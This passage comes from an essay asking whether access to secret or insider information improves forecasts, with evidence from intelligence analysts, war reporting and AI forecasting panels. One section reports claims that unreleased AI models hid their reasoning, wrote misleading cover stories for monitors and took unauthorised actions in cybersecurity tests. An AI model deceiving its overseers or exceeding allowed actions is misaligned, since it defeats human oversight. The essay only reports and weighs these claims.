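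The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. As before, this is calibration error (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182) plus the uncertainty of the events (0.240). Someone who gave every event the overall rate at which such events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many forecasts. About 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, and analysts used words like "could" or "might" in about another 16% of all forecasts. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% probabilities raised the average score only to 0.097.

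These analysts had access to secrets but were underconfident, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. For example, when they gave events a 75% chance, a forecast of about 90% would have been more accurate. Mandel later suggested that the pressure of accountability makes analysts cautious. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

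None of this shows that secret information helped, because nobody without it forecast the same events. The analysts' secret information and expertise together would have barely reduced the error if a careful newspaper reader would have scored 0.08 on the 1,514 questions, but would have halved it if the reader would have scored 0.15. Forecasting that two countries will not go to war within six months may not require secret information.

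Mandel and Barnes compare their results with Tetlock's earlier research on political experts. The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of Tetlock's best experts explained about 20%. But Tetlock's experts answered different questions, and results depend heavily on how hard the questions are. The Canadian forecasts were off from perfect calibration by about 13 percentage points. By the same calculation, the US analysts' market was off by about 22 points and the US reports by 31. All three groups had access to secrets, so something else must account for most of the difference between them. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard.

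### Why secrets can seem better than they are

People tend to rate information more highly because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on US foreign policy:

- Participants recommending what to do about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information labelled secret than to public information.
- Participants read documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them as better when the label on them was "secret".
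- Participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was labelled secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions rested on secret information.

One of the experiments used real papers from 1995 about whether the US should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, according to The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*. The government had since released the papers, so the researchers could present the same text as either secret or public and attribute any difference in the ratings to the label.

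The secrecy label had a fairly small effect. In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, Richey (2013) reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The higher rating may be reasonable, because governments take trouble to protect information they consider valuable, and a reader who can't judge a document directly might treat the label as a hint of its value. The hint should matter much less to an expert who can assess the contents. The experiments measured ratings and recommendations but didn't test whether the label made forecasts less accurate.

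Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that secrets did more harm by changing whom people listened to. He made this argument to Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government for the first time. Ellsberg was then a respected analyst of the Vietnam War who had worked for the Pentagon and the research organisation RAND. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (Mother Jones, 2010) reprints his account of what he told Kissinger.

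Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. At first Kissinger would be exhilarated, and would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without the secret information. After about two weeks he would start to think that everyone without the clearances was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that the secret material was often wrong and left a great deal out.

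By then he would have stopped learning from outsiders. Whenever he listened to an expert without clearances, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this exercise is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening, and that he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

Ellsberg's account is testimony from his own memoir and doesn't measure anything. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of the book, questions his understanding of his relations with other people. But the mechanism he describes is specific. A person who stops listening to outsiders loses the information in their views, and that loss could outweigh what the clearances add, particularly on a subject where much of the best evidence is public.

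### Advisers cleared to see confidential AI material

Government advisers who read labs' confidential material are in much the same position as these analysts. The intelligence studies give little reason to assume that such advisers will forecast better than a well-organised group of outsiders. But the studies don't justify ignoring what the advisers have seen. Most of the tournament's questions were about events that no agency controlled, whereas a lab's test results can largely settle what an unreleased model can do.

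Confidential documents may contain a lab's own forecasts on long-range questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and an adviser could easily mistake these forecasts for evidence. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers gained little accuracy from moving their own forecasts towards a report's conclusions.

A government could measure how much access improves forecasts by copying part of that study. Advisers would write down numerical probabilities before and after a confidential briefing, and officials would score both sets once the outcomes were known. Outsiders could answer the same questions, which can often be public even if the briefing is not. Officials would need to combine both groups' forecasts by the same method to avoid repeating the confusion over the 30% claim. Questions about the next model or the next set of test results would resolve within months, though long-range questions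 would take years.

Ellsberg's warning may apply more strongly to AI than to Vietnam, because outsiders can use the released models, read the published research and run their own tests. If people who join a lab learn news only about 2.5 months early, as Buck guessed, an adviser who stops listening to people without clearance would lose much of outsiders' knowledge in exchange for a short lead.

Officials may also give an adviser too much credit for having read confidential information. In the third secrecy experiment, people judged a decision more favorably when it was based on secret information. Officials usually can't see the evidence themselves, and neither can the outside experts who might have found a mistake in it. The adviser's forecasting record would be a better guide to their accuracy than their security clearance.

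## Reporters with privileged access and the accuracy of what they reported

Journalists rarely give probabilities, so researchers can seldom calculate Brier scores for them. The evidence about reporters with privileged access concerns the tone of their reports, the sources they relied on and whether their claims proved true. Most of it comes from the 2003 Iraq war, where researchers could compare reporters close to the US military or government with others covering the same events.

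### Reporters who travelled with the troops

About 600 journalists lived and travelled with military units during the invasion of Iraq. In return, they signed a contract that allowed officials to review their reports before release, escort them at all times and dismiss them for any reason. The sociologist Andrew Lindner describes these terms in *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, published in Contexts.

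*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) studied 291 articles from four large US newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, in Afghanistan in 2001 and in the 1991 Gulf War. Four students rated each article's tone towards the military, how trustworthy it made the troops look, and how much it focused on particular people and incidents instead of the wider war.

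| Measure | Scale | Embedded reporters | Other reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military | 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.42 |
| Trustworthiness of the troops | 1 to 5 | 4.66 | 3.92 |
| Focus on people and incidents | 1 to 5 | 4.56 | 2.82 |

The gap in tone between embedded and other reporters is about one standard deviation, which is large. But the neutral point on that scale is 4, so the average embedded article was only slightly favourable, and it was closer to neutral than the average article by other reporters. Coverage of the 2003 invasion as a whole was no more favourable than coverage of the two earlier wars, even though many more reporters were embedded.

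The four students worked in public affairs for the Defense Department. Pfau and colleagues argue that any pro-military bias would have affected both groups of articles, but the students learned from the articles which reporters were embedded and could have rated the embedded reporters' articles more generously. The comparison also seems to mix the three wars, since only 128 of the 283 articles it includes for the third measure came from 2003.

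The difference was smaller on television. *Embedding the Truth* (2005), a study of network and cable news by Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert, found a supportive tone among 9% of embedded reporters and 5.6% of those working independently, according to Contexts. Embedded reporters also had one of the highest shares of neutral stories.

The military may also have given access to reporters it expected to be sympathetic, so living with the troops may not explain all of the difference. Al Jazeera Journalism Review reports that Chelsea Manning, a former military intelligence analyst, has said the military tends to select such reporters.

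#### What embedded reporters saw and missed

These studies measured how reporters wrote about the war and did not check their claims against later evidence. A warm tone does not show that a report was wrong, since a reporter can admire a unit and still be right about which bridge it captured and how many soldiers it lost.

In his own study, Lindner examined content instead of tone. He and two assistants coded 742 articles by 156 print journalists from the first six weeks of the war. Embedded reporters used a soldier as a source in 93% of their articles, more than twice as often as independent reporters who could travel freely. About half of the embedded reporters' articles covered combat or troop movements, so they did not write only about brave or homesick soldiers. However, independent reporters covered combat and troop movements nearly as often.

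Embedded reporters mostly missed what was happening to Iraqis. 12% of their articles mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30% of independent reporters' articles and half of those by reporters based in Baghdad. One embedded reporter, George C. Wilson, compared himself to the second dog in a sled team, which mostly sees the dog in front and can't leave the harness to explore.

Someone who read only embedded reports could have badly underestimated the harm to civilians, even if every sentence was true. Those reports were probably useful for forecasting how fast a unit would reach Baghdad, but much less so for forecasting how Iraqis would react to an occupation. Baghdad-based reporters had a similarly narrow view from the other side. Lindner found that independent reporters, who interviewed both soldiers and civilians, produced the most balanced coverage.

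### Two sets of sources on Iraq's weapons

Before invading Iraq, the US government said that the country was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but searches after the invasion did not find them. On September 8, 2002, the main story in the New York Times cited Bush administration officials in reporting that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, a step towards an atomic bomb. Some government experts thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, but the article mentioned doubts only after 1,700 words.

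In May 2004, The New York Times published *The Times and Iraq*, a review of hundreds of its articles. The editors were proud of much of the coverage, but found that many of the weak articles relied on Iraqi defectors and exiles who wanted the US to overthrow Saddam Hussein. US officials who favoured intervention often confirmed the exiles' stories, but some of those officials had themselves believed false information from the exiles, so their confirmation was not independent.

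One defector said he had worked on secret weapons facilities, including one under a Baghdad hospital, and the paper put his claims on its front page in December 2001. US officials took him back to Iraq in 2004 to point out the sites, but found no evidence that anyone had used them for weapons programmes. The paper did not report this until the editors' review.

Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain, were more sceptical. Two days before the story about the tubes, they reported that officials were worried about the lack of hard evidence of Iraqi weapons. *Going It Alone* (Ritea, 2004) quotes one of them, Warren Strobel, who said they mostly talked to "lower-level people or dissidents", while the Times mainly talked to senior officials. Their editor thought the lower-ranking staff were closest to the information. Strobel said that as the stories continued, the White House tried to exclude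 Knight Ridder from briefings.

Fear of losing access may have affected other newspapers. A senior Times editor told Massing (2004) that some reporters had relied heavily on Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi opposition leader, and so would not write too critically about him. That would be an example of capture, but it is only one editor's explanation. Judith Miller, the most criticized reporter, said people had exaggerated her ties to Chalabi. Massing found that only one of her front-page weapons stories before the war came from a defector Chalabi had supplied.

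#### Why one case can't settle the question

The contrast between senior and junior sources is not clear-cut. One of Knight Ridder's early stories quoted senior officials with access to intelligence and also reported that Iraq was "aggressively trying to rebuild" its weapons programmes. Michael Gordon, Miller's co-author on the story about the tubes, told Massing that the story had correctly reported the majority view among US intelligence agencies. If so, the newspaper accurately reported its sources' mistaken beliefs.

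The newspapers also differed in ways other than access. The Times editors blamed themselves for being too eager to publish scoops, while Knight Ridder owned several papers in towns that were sending troops to the war and felt a special obligation to get the story right. Some useful evidence required no privileged sources. Walter Pincus of the Washington Post, for instance, became sceptical partly by reading old reports from UN weapons inspectors.

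People remember this case because the senior officials were wrong. A fair comparison of the two kinds of source would require a sample of claims from each, including forgotten stories in which junior staff raised false alarms. Suppose senior officials are right 80% of the time and dissenting junior staff 60% of the time. If the two groups' errors are independent, the dissenters will be right and the officials wrong in 12% of cases (0.6 × 0.2), and a few of those cases may become famous.

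One weapons expert wrote to The New York Review of Books to accuse Massing of cherry-picking and of giving an incomplete account of what experts had believed. The columnist Nicholas Kristof told PBS that even officials who had served under President Clinton were convinced that Iraq had such weapons. A forecaster who consulted only officials with access might therefore have been very confident and wrong, whichever party those officials came from.

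### Fears about unreleased AI models

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on November 24, described a dispute over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources familiar with the dispute said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

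Readers can check parts of this reporting. The labs clearly have powerful unreleased models, because an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some employees also express their fears under their own names. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That July, nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed a letter calling for regulation to slow AI development, according to KEYT.

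It is much harder to tell how many employees think the models are too dangerous to release. Suppose 5,000 people at the two labs know enough to have an opinion. If 1% of them were that worried, there would be 50 potential sources, enough for a report like this one. If half were, there would be 2,500. The number of sources barely helps a reader tell these cases apart, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. The sources' agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than two dozen independent tests would be, because colleagues at one lab base their views on much of the same information.

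A report that would probably have appeared even if its sources were wrong shouldn't change a reader's mind very much. To take invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the labs can't make these models safe enough to release. If such a report had a 90% chance of appearing when that was true and a 60% chance when it was false, the reader's probability should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

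Mills also reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. Despite their access, they had apparently not foreseen their own models' progress, which is a reason for caution about their longer-range forecasts.

#### Motives on both sides

Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about danger partly to make their products seem all-powerful. Employees who own shares could benefit from that impression. But a financial motive fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that equity is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong, and people who resign in protest are likely to be among the most worried.

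Readers have even less information for judging anonymous sources. These sources may be like Knight Ridder's, who were close to the evidence and worried that their superiors were misrepresenting it, or like the Iraqi defectors, who wanted a particular policy and described things that reporters couldn't inspect. Some of the sources in the Axios report want a halt to training, so the second possibility is at least worth considering.

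An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back and had delayed the main stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These replies are consistent with serious safety concerns but don't confirm that the models are uncontrollable.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are further evidence that control can fail. They make the sources' account more believable, but they don't show that the labs will be unable to prevent similar failures.

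### An earlier report from inside a lab

Reporting on Anthropic's Mythos model gives some indication of which inside claims are accurate. On March 29, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials about the unreleased model. The company thought Mythos would make massive cyberattacks more likely that year, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026). Fortune had also obtained a draft blog post about the model.

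Anthropic later announced Mythos Preview and said it needed to warn the public about what such models could do, so the reporters were right that the model existed and that the company was worried about its hacking abilities. Axios reported that Anthropic expected rivals to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months. Anyone can score that forecast once the period ends, if they agree on what counts as similar.

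The cyberattack forecast is much harder to score. A source said a large attack "may" happen in 2026, so a year without one would not prove the source wrong. An attack would not show that Mythos had made attacks more likely, either. Reporters with inside sources seem to have been most clearly right about facts the lab already knew, as the comparison with stock analysts would suggest.

### What reporters agree to in return

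AI labs do not appear to publish standard terms for reporters, unlike the Pentagon, whose embedding contract was public. The labs can decide which reporters to invite and what to show them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI briefed the press about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

Pre-publication review is especially risky when a reporter sees evidence that nobody else can check. In April 2003, Judith Miller of The New York Times reported from Iraq that a scientist had told a US weapons-hunting team that chemical weapons had recently been destroyed. The military let her see a letter said to be from him but did not let her interview him. Officials also asked her to leave out details of the chemicals and approved her article before publication, according to The Nation's *‘Scoops’ and Truth at the Times*. The New York Times later admitted that it had never followed up on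 whether his claims were true.

A news outlet may also feel obliged to a lab that funds it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* reports that OpenAI is paying the newsletters' start-up costs and that Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free coverage. There is no evidence that the deal gives Axios reporters special access to the lab or gives OpenAI any control over what they write. The November report was not flattering to OpenAI, which counts against the deal having bought favourable coverage, although one report can't rule out subtler effects.

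Reporters who rely on employees instead of arranged visits avoid some of these problems. Anonymous sources can describe things that a lab would remove from an official assessment, as Anthropic removed parts of METR's. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, on-the-record interviews will understate how worried insiders are, and reporters will learn the extent of that worry only from confidential conversations.

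Reporters could make such conversations more useful to forecasters by saying how many employees they approached, how many of those disagreed with the main claim, and how many had worked directly with the models. They could also ask each source for a forecast with a probability and a date, such as the chance that either company will release, within a year, a model at least as capable as its current internal one. Readers could check these forecasts later without knowing the sources' names.

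## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

Participants in forecasting tournaments give a probability and a date, which anonymous sources rarely give reporters. In several tournaments, experts, superforecasters and the public have answered the same AI questions. None appears to have published separate accuracy scores for people who work at frontier labs, but the results show how much expertise helped on AI questions and which facts outsiders failed to predict.

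### Expertise without access

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

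The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, roughly the difference between ranking 43rd and 50th out of 100. The gap was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times that gap. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

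Experts did better than superforecasters on AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
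| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four outcomes is a very small sample, and these four are closely related. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them, so the experts' lead is not much better evidence than a lead on one question.

Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, they will seem perceptive only when progress is fast. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism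 as well as knowledge.

Expertise and optimism are both different from access to a lab. An AI expert may have seen only published research, and a lab's finance manager may know its secrets without ever having trained a model. The institute's summary of the tournament does not separate experts who worked at labs from the rest, and many of the 80 experts specialised in subjects other than AI.

Access could have mattered a great deal that summer. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 in about August 2022, while the tournament was under way, and released the model the following March. Unlike a leading university professor, an OpenAI researcher who had seen the model's early test scores would have known part of the answer to some of the benchmark questions.

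#### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers also examined whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes later this century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is fairly weak evidence that no connection exists. The participants' scores were based on 38 questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Most participants were also skilled, so there was less variation in accuracy to compare with their views on risk. But the result does mean that nobody can yet use short-run scores to choose between very different estimates of the danger from AI. In a 2023 study of 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together domain experts who were worried about AI and sceptics who were mainly superforecasters.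 The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

#### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted. They estimated a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. It suggests that question wording can change these forecasts by more than access plausibly could.

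The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had responded to real progress or were continuing an old habit of predicting that human-level AI was about 15 to 25 years away.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions, until about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

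Todd gives one median for all the researchers, with no separate figures for industry and academia, so the survey can't show whether people at labs expected this. It does show that having published at leading AI conferences was not enough for researchers to foresee one of the field's most important advances less than two years ahead.

### Lab staff on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to directly testing whether lab access improves forecasts. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has sent the panel monthly surveys, with written rules for deciding the correct answers and payments tied to accuracy. The institute also records where the experts work, so it could score lab employees separately.

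The panel had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Of the 76 in industry, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*. These 20 made up about 6% of the panel. Nvidia mainly designs chips, so fewer than 20 may have worked at frontier labs, and some of those probably couldn't see their company's most secret work.

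Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, drew on 57 industry professionals. If the same share worked at the five companies, about 15 of the 57 did.

Lab staff who join the panel may differ from those who don't. By the time of its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute had identified 1,640 potential industry participants, and 57 of them (3.5%) had completed a survey. The share was 11% among policy specialists. Employees who know the most may have a particular reason to stay away, because a precise forecast with a written explanation could reveal a confidential result. Employees who do take part might also deliberately answer as outsiders would.

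#### Similar predictions

The institute compared the forecasts of its four expert groups on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. There were 68 comparisons for each of the six pairs of groups, and half of all comparisons involved people in industry.

With a 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20 significant results. The institute considered the 32 observed results similar to that number. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time, but they are not independent, because the same people answered related questions. The groups may differ slightly, but the data give little support to the idea that people in the AI industry expect much faster progress than other experts.

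The institute compared these predictions before most of the outcomes were known, but the comparisons still provide some evidence about accuracy. If two groups give the same median forecast, those medians will be equally accurate whatever happens. If insiders had useful private information, their forecasts should have differed from everyone else's.

About three quarters of the industry group worked outside the five companies, so even a large difference in the insiders' forecasts might barely change the group's average. Suppose the 20 employees of those companies knew something that led them to give probabilities 20 percentage points higher than everyone else. The industry group's average would rise by only 20 × 20/76, or about 5 points. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 76 would vary by about 4 points through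 chance alone, so a test would usually miss the 5-point difference.

#### A corrected result

The first version of the LEAP report also overstated what the panel had said about rapid progress. It reported a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI would, among other things, outcompete any human software engineer. The panellists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

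The difference matters because a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The corrected figure therefore doesn't measure how likely the experts thought lab leaders' predictions were to come true.

### How LEAP's forecasts have turned out

The institute designed LEAP partly to compare the accuracy of different expert groups, but it does not appear to have published that comparison yet. For now, readers can only compare outcomes with the median forecasts of experts or superforecasters.

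| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming tasks | Experts: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% by the turn of 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

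The METR time horizon measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A horizon of three hours at 80% success means that AI succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours.

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was writing about how people had underestimated AI, so these questions aren't a random sample. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But the FrontierMath error was large. AI passed the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030 more than four years early, and at launch only 23% of experts had expected AI to score 90% or more by that date.

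The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less dramatic when counted in problems rather than percentages. The hard section of the relevant question set had 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved just one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

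#### Answers that already existed inside a lab

Two of these questions come close to a natural experiment on access. The LiveCodeBench Pro question ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, and GPT-5.2's score became known after the survey closed. OpenAI must have been testing the model, or something close to it, for at least part of that time. An employee who knew how well it programmed would have had good reason to forecast more than 14%.

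The same thing happened the following spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, that asked respondents to predict the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year. The longest published at the time was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had been briefing officials about Mythos since at least March, so some of its staff had used the model before the survey opened.

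The institute could show whether access had helped by publishing forecasts from OpenAI employees on the first question and from Anthropic employees on the second. Those groups would be tiny, since 20 people came from five companies. Forecasters who answered the second survey in its last few days could also have seen METR's result.

#### Superforecasters changed their minds

When LEAP launched, superforecasters usually expected slightly less AI progress than experts did. By spring 2026 that had partly reversed. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach a METR time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly earlier, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050 for experts, assuming that most panellists would agree AGI had arrived before 2100. LEAP defined AGI as a system that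 could do nearly all non-physical professional work better than most professionals.

Superforecasters without special access can therefore move past AI experts in less than a year, presumably by following public results. A comparison from 2022 or 2025 may no longer show which group is more accurate.

Superforecasters were also the most optimistic group about AI's ability to forecast, a subject on which they are the experts. Their median prediction was that AI would beat top human forecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's account of these results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026, AI agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled human forecasters. That is short of beating them, but it suggests that even 2028 may have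 been a cautious forecast.

### How far public information went in 2025

The AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mostly through its AI newsletter and the social network X. Many were the junior AI professionals with short timelines described earlier. Epoch AI does not report how many worked at labs, but the survey probably shows roughly how well interested outsiders could forecast using public information.

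Some forecasters also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges did contain it.

| Question | Known level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
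| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, and the errors went in both directions. The ranges on the five benchmarks were reasonably well calibrated, although only 127 to 149 people gave valid ones for each question. Outsiders could forecast benchmarks without inside information because labs publish most of the scores, and they could extend the trends.

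The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the combined forecast. During the survey, OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model, when the best previous result was 2%. Earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by then, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. In Epoch AI's analysis, the median before o3's release was about 30 percentage points below the final score, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it.

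That change gives a rough idea of how much knowing one unpublished result could improve a forecast. Just before the announcement, OpenAI staff who knew o3's score had information that outsiders lacked. Once outsiders learned the score, their typical error fell from about 30 points to about 10. However, the people who answered before and after may have differed in other ways, and some of the improvement may have come from o3's other results. The advantage was also brief, because OpenAI published the score a year before the question closed.

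Knowing a benchmark well did not ensure an accurate forecast. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, and the analyst who reviewed the survey had expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. The analyst had based this on the number of problems at undergraduate, graduate and research level, and now thinks these levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. The survey's median forecast of 40% was closer to the actual score.

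#### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Revenue is the clearest case where access should have helped, because each lab's leaders could see their own company's accounts. But seeing the current accounts would have corrected only part of the error.

The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion for the labs' annualised revenue, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the eventual $30.4 billion.

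Epoch AI thinks the gain would have been smaller. Many forecasters seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion, which would remove about 22% of the gap. Either way, most of the error came from growth that had not happened yet, as revenue rose almost fivefold in one year. Executives may have seen signs of this growth before anyone else, such as signed contracts and monthly sales, but they could not have known the final figure in January.

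Access would also have been uneven. An OpenAI executive could not see Anthropic's or xAI's accounts, and the question asked for the total.

#### Forecasting a lab's own risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. (A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

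Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but access seems particularly relevant to risk here because OpenAI ran the tests and decided what the results meant. Many outsiders doubted that models could help people create new biological threats. They gave too little weight to another way models could reach the high level, by helping people who had only basic training. Staff who had seen the tests would probably have had a better idea of how close models were to that level.

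Some forecasters had also expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking abilities. Lab employees could have checked this guess about company policy by asking a colleague.

These results don't show whose long-range views are better. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

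### How many insiders a test would need

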